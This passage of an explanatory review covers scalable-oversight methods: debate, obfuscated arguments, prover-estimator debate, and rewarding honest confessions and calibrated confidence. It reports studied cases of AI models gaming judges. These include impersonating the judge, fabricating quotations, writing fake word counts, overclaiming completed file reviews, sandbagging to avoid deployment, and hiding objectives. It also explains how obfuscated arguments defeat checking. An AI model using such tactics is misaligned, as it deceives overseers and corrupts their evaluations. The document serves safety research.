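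The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to give an answer that survives the strongest objection, and that answer will usually be true. Irving and colleagues treated this as something researchers would have to test for each kind of question and judge.

The simplest example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better again. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection that would change the judge's mind, Alice resigns and Bali wins. Alice could not have switched to Hawaii halfway through, because that would have conceded that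 Bali was better than Alaska.

The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but that can be enough. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and gives 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and points to it. Alice must then split that half, and the process repeats. After about ten rounds, one number is left that Alice has wrongly counted as prime, such as 799. The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 799 is 17 × 47.

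Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE by hearing two models debate, provided the models debate perfectly and have unlimited computing power. PSPACE includes finding the best move in Go if the length of the game is limited. A judge who hears from only one model can settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

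"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game.

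### Two debaters or one adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF and the Old Bailey trials that had no defence lawyer.

The first clear successes for debate came from experiments that used the QuALITY reading test and hid the passage from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports that this advantage appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

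Khan and colleagues got debate to work with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Julian Michael points out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

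Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) addressed this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by training a better-calibrated judge. They also trained the debaters' weights through self-play instead of selecting among finished arguments. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. No form of consultancy they tried produced a significant gain.

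In all these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also covered mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge working alone. Some of the earlier benefit evidently came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which does not help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

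These models are long out of date, but results with newer ones are similarly mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and defended its answer to a weaker judge. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

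| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the first three pairs, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

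*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how debate affects human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in front of people who had first said which of two statements they believed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a session with a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

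This supports debate as a way to correct mistaken beliefs, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

### Training with an opponent

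Those experiments mostly measured whether a debate helps a judge reach a verdict. For training, it matters more whether the answering model becomes more accurate as it learns to win debates.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained one model to play both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her answer, and Bob's was the rest, so a 6 to 2 vote for Alice's answer gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

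Without Bob, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak itself was only slightly higher. The model reached 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% when trained directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered

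(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Keeping accuracy near the peak is arguably the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Debate training can also make solutions more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Solutions became more accurate than in training without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic attacked everything in harsh, emotive language. Accuracy may have risen anyway because the training compared several solutions to the same problem, and a critic that lowers all their scores equally does not change which one scores best. The results come from one training run per setting, and the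 experimenters had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic.

It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring the ones that scored best. On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference.

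Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than none. The results may differ because picking the best of 50 solutions can find only tricks the model already uses occasionally, while reinforcement learning can develop new ones that a fixed critic is not prepared for. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 problems.

### When persuasive debaters help the judge

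Persuasiveness and accuracy rose together most clearly where debaters could not invent their evidence. In the QuALITY experiments, debaters could quote the hidden passage, and software verified the quotations. The pixels in the digit experiment were also real. The Old Bailey prosecutor had no such restriction and made up a confession. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob also began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them.

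The opponents also have to be evenly matched. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

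Having the last word can be another unfair advantage. In one version of the Qwen experiment, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first statement and then denounce it in its final one, when the other side could no longer reply. With the weakened Gemini judge, letting Alice respond to Bob raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without her reply. Accuracy rose even though the debate did not become more civil, as Alice's replies contained more capital letters and accusations.

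Both models came to largely disregard instructions that conflicted with their rewards. The experimenters told Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating those solutions, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

Finally, the judge has to check the debaters' claims. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critic's opinion. This is a hypothesis about when debate works, since it rests on only five pairs.

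A specific objection is easier to check than an overall verdict. If a critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, the judge can test it. The judge in the Gemini experiment had a harder job because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, and an answer can be right despite a faulty step. When the experimenters used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing this judge of the truth, Bob learned slowly. Bob learned to classify the solutions correctly when that was its only task, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

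### Does persuasion generalise better than truth?

In the bachelor's thesis *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi (2025) argues that debaters learn skills that transfer better to new questions when they are rewarded for winning than when they are rewarded for helping the judge find the truth.

The experiment changed the debaters' prompts but not the models' weights. It started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts argued over QuALITY questions before a judge that could not see the passage. Each of 20 generations removed the weaker half of nearly every family, and a language model wrote variations on the remaining prompts. In the persuasion version, a prompt scored when its debater won, whether or not the answer it defended was correct. In the truth version, two prompts scored as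 a team when the judge chose the correct answer.

Reedi then measured the *generalisation gap*, which is performance on the training questions minus performance on new ones. The table shows the gaps for the smallest and largest sets of questions.

| Model size | 3 questions (persuasion, truth) | 100 questions (persuasion, truth) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −2.3, 11.7 | −0.4, 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.5, 3.3 | −0.3, −1.9 |
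| 72 billion | −7.1, 2.6 | −0.4, 2.8 |

The gap of 11.7 points shows that prompts selected for accuracy on three questions can do much worse on others, which is unsurprising with so few. The persuasion version had less opportunity to overfit because its score did not depend on the answers. A small gap does not mean high accuracy, since prompts that left the judge guessing on both sets would have no gap.

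The persuasion version often matched or beat the truth version's accuracy on new questions. Prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate judgements, with a correlation of 0.89 in one setting. But that figure covers all seven families, including one that Reedi deliberately kept bad at debating, which probably strengthened the correlation. In Reedi's example run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training for persuasion is a safe substitute for training for truth.

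### Obfuscated arguments

The debate over the count of primes worked because Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from locating the error by making an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw. They call this an *obfuscated argument* and observed it in debates between people about physics questions.

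Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to know which. If Alice keeps dividing the range into smaller pieces, nearly every piece contains no factor, so Alice will win almost any spot check.

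A true conclusion may need a long argument, so the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. If the judge did, a dishonest opponent could get a sound argument rejected by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong, checking 100 of them at random will find the error 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the judge finds no errors, just as with a sound argument.

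Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. Soon the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough unchallenged false claims to support the answer easily. A judge might learn to recognise the trick with prime factors, but Barnes and Christiano found no way to distinguish the physics arguments from honest ones.

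This objection is more serious than the finding that capital letters can sway a judge, because it applies even to a perfectly careful judge. It also undermines the central claim of the 2018 proposal, since the honest debater may correctly identify the answer as false and still be unable to refute it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search or that remain valid despite a few mistakes. The training experiments on competition mathematics provide little evidence about this problem, because a critic can usually read the whole solution.

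### Betting on the parts of an argument

An earlier reply, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was to examine only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but no longer require Bob to find the flaw:

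1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into smaller ones, and Bob assigns probabilities to those.
3. Alice chooses one of them, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides it again.
4. At the end, a person judges a claim that is simple enough to check.

Alice earns a reward for correctly naming the direction of Bob's error and loses if the direction is wrong. The reward is proportional to the size of the error. In the earlier rounds, the error is the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by Bob's probabilities for its parts.

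Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each part has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way again, Bob's next estimate is off by about 1 point. Alice can earn a large reward only by identifying a part that Bob has badly misjudged, which she can't do without knowing where the flaw is.

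Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computing, provided that Alice divides each claim into only a few parts. But Bob could also assign low probabilities to the parts of a true argument. For an honest Alice to win, the argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion:

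chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller. For example, say 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Suppose 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are wrong, which is just enough to overturn the conclusion. Each of the 60 then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion has a 100% chance of failing, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, one mistake at a random step overturns the conclusion. Each step then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

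The difference has a large effect on training. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/100,000,000 for the chain. Bob has to make his errors smaller than this minimum so that a dishonest Alice can't earn as much by exploiting them, and the computing this takes grows rapidly.

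If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim. In a safety assessment, rejecting a true claim is better than accepting a false one, but the method could exclude much of the reasoning that people would want to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should already be suspicious of conclusions that depend on many imprecise judgements all being right. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later joined as authors.

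The guarantee also assumes that an honest Alice knows the answer to every part and that people judge the final claims correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists stability and good human input among the assumptions a safety argument would have to defend. Neither is easy to establish for alignment research, where people may share a mistaken assumption about many pieces of correlated evidence. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break a question into parts.

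## Rewarding an honest report separately from the work

In a debate, a second model has to find the flaws in an answer. The model that wrote the answer may already be able to identify some of them, since it took the shortcuts that caused them. Agents often report unfinished work when a user asks, but their unprompted reports are much less reliable.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on long but feasible file reviews, such as checking a code repository for security problems, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. More than half of these incomplete reviews claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times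 as often as agents that looked at every file.

### Why one score rewards overselling

Suppose a judge reads a piece of work and the model's report on it, then gives 1 point if it believes the work is sound and 0 if it doesn't. The judge can always check a flaw that the report points out, but it notices a hidden flaw only 30% of the time. A model with flawed work then earns 0 points if it admits the flaw and an average of 0.7 if it hides the flaw.

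Now suppose the work and the report have separate scores. The judge scores the work without seeing the report, then gives the report 1 point if it seems accurate.

| Work and report | Joint score | Separate score for the work | Separate score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no flaw reported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound, imaginary flaw reported | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, flaw admitted | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
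| Flawed, flaw hidden | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Admitting the flaw loses 0.7 points under the joint score but gains 0.3 under separate scores. The judge is still just as easy to fool, but a report that fools it now scores lower than an honest one.

Training that rewards only the result also discourages models from admitting failure, though less predictably than the table suggests. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that often admitted its failures and trained it to combine four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, an admission gets the same low reward as the failed attempt it describes. Even so, the admission rate, averaged across 20 training runs, fell only from 68% to 63%.

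The larger effect was on consistency. Individual runs ended with admission rates from 26% to 90%, while the share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%. When the experimenters restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, the admission rates ended between 11% and 88%. Keeping the task's reward from affecting the report raised admissions by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger experiments did not show that it made runs more consistent. Removing the penalty for honesty may therefore not be enough unless training also rewards honesty.

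### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded honesty separately from the answer. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession*, a second output that reports how well the model's answer followed instructions.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied. The model must then report whether it satisfied each one and describe any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores this report, called a confession, on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and all the uncertainties are included.

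The score for the confession never changes the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained. The judge does not need to know the right answer, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks. The experimenters added them 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

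OpenAI then tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to make it scheme, hack rewards, break instructions or hallucinate. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, not just the bad ones, so the share of bad answers it didn't confess to depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

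### When the answer was hacking its reward

A confession judge can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to fool it. To test this, the experimenters trained the model's answers and confessions against the same weaker judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting words.

In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

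As training went on, the judge got worse at recognising answers that broke the word limits. The model's confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the chances of reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, hacking is more likely to earn the reward. If it also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false confession, it still does better to confess honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time. This is likely because the model can show exactly how it cheated, which is easier than inventing a convincing story. The judge's task is also easier, since it only has to check one admitted fault instead of searching a whole answer for faults.

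This is encouraging, but it doesn't clearly show that the confession reward made the model more honest. A model that learns a trick may also become better at describing it. Running the same training without the confession reward would separate the two effects. Miscounting words is also an easy fault to admit and verify.

### What training changed

In a January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a specific instruction, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

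The exception was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The test instructions said developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the model appeared to confess less often. Most of the drop came from borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. For a safety assessment, the motive matters more than the wrong answers.

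OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. This suggests that the model rarely tried to hide anything, so the experiment is a weak test of whether confession training works on a model that is trying to hide something. Some of the improvement may have come from the model checking more thoroughly.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) reports a harder test, in which the original model lied about a hidden objective when questioned. After the model was fine-tuned on honest self-reports, questioning it detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, up from 0. An F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are right, and 1 is perfect. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning only taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, so the honesty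 carried over to a quite different subject.

Separate rewards still change the same network, so training a model to confess could affect how it answers, and training it to persuade a judge could affect how it confesses. *Split Personality Training* avoids the first problem by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works.

### Paying too much for faults

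A reward for admitting faults can also produce false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how large the reward should be. They trained models to say whether a Python function was correct. A model earned b points for calling the function correct, with no check. If it called the function buggy, it had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it earned r points if the input worked. On a buggy function, reporting the bug pays better on average when

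p × r > b

where p is the chance that the model's input works. For one model, p was 0.735 before training, so if b is 1, r has to be above about 1.36. No run above this threshold ended with the model calling nearly all buggy functions correct. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest in related experiments, because the model became better at proving its claims before bluffing took over.

When r was about 4.1, however, the model called about half of the correct functions buggy. The model had not written these functions, but developers who reward confessions face a similar tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms.

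### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model often cannot tell whether its answer is wrong but can estimate the chance that it is right. A *proper scoring rule* rewards it for stating that chance accurately. The best-known is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always says 60%, its average penalty is

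0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

If it says 95%, the penalty is smaller when it is right but much larger when it is wrong:

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.0015 + 0.361 ≈ 0.36

Stating 60% confidence gives the lowest average penalty because the difference between confidence and outcome is squared. Without squaring, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate. The self-assessment reward for DeepSeek's proofs used an unsquared difference of this kind.

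Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness:

reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong − (stated confidence − outcome)²

This combines the work and the report into one score again. A model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, but it would score zero. If it states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, so a 60% chance scores 0.36. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

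Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic rule, the average penalty for an honest report of 50% would be 0.69. That would leave an average reward of −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

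| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward made confidence much more accurate with almost no loss in correctness. On other tasks, confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, though training for correctness alone made it less accurate than it had been before training. A model that is right 62% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer 62% confidence, but those scores wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

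*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) separates the report further from the work by training only the confidence a model states for an answer it has already given. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Computing the Brier score requires knowing whether each answer was right, so developers can't train with it directly on questions nobody can answer.

### Faults that stay hidden

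Confessions do not need an answer key, but they depend on the model noticing its errors. Bowkis and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents learn people's mistaken judgements about what counts as evidence of safety. An agent that had learned these mistakes could honestly report that it had found no problem.

A confession that nothing is wrong is also harder to judge, because checking it is as hard as checking the work. Suppose an agent subtly tampers with a measurement. The judge would notice this unaided only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject an honest explanation 5% of the time. Hiding the tampering would then succeed 99% of the time and admitting it only 95%, so the separate reward would encourage the agent to hide it.

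*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished its task, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Better lie detection may help, but *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a high share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

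Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the instructions on its list but not mention a fault nobody thought to ask about. They see the model's visible reasoning as complementary evidence because it has no fixed format.

In the reward table, flawed work still earns 0.7 even after the model fully admits the flaw, so training can keep reinforcing such work. Lowering that reward whenever the model confessed would bring back the joint score and its incentive to hide faults. Developers can instead use confessions to find the tests that the model has learned to exploit, and repair those tests before the next training run.
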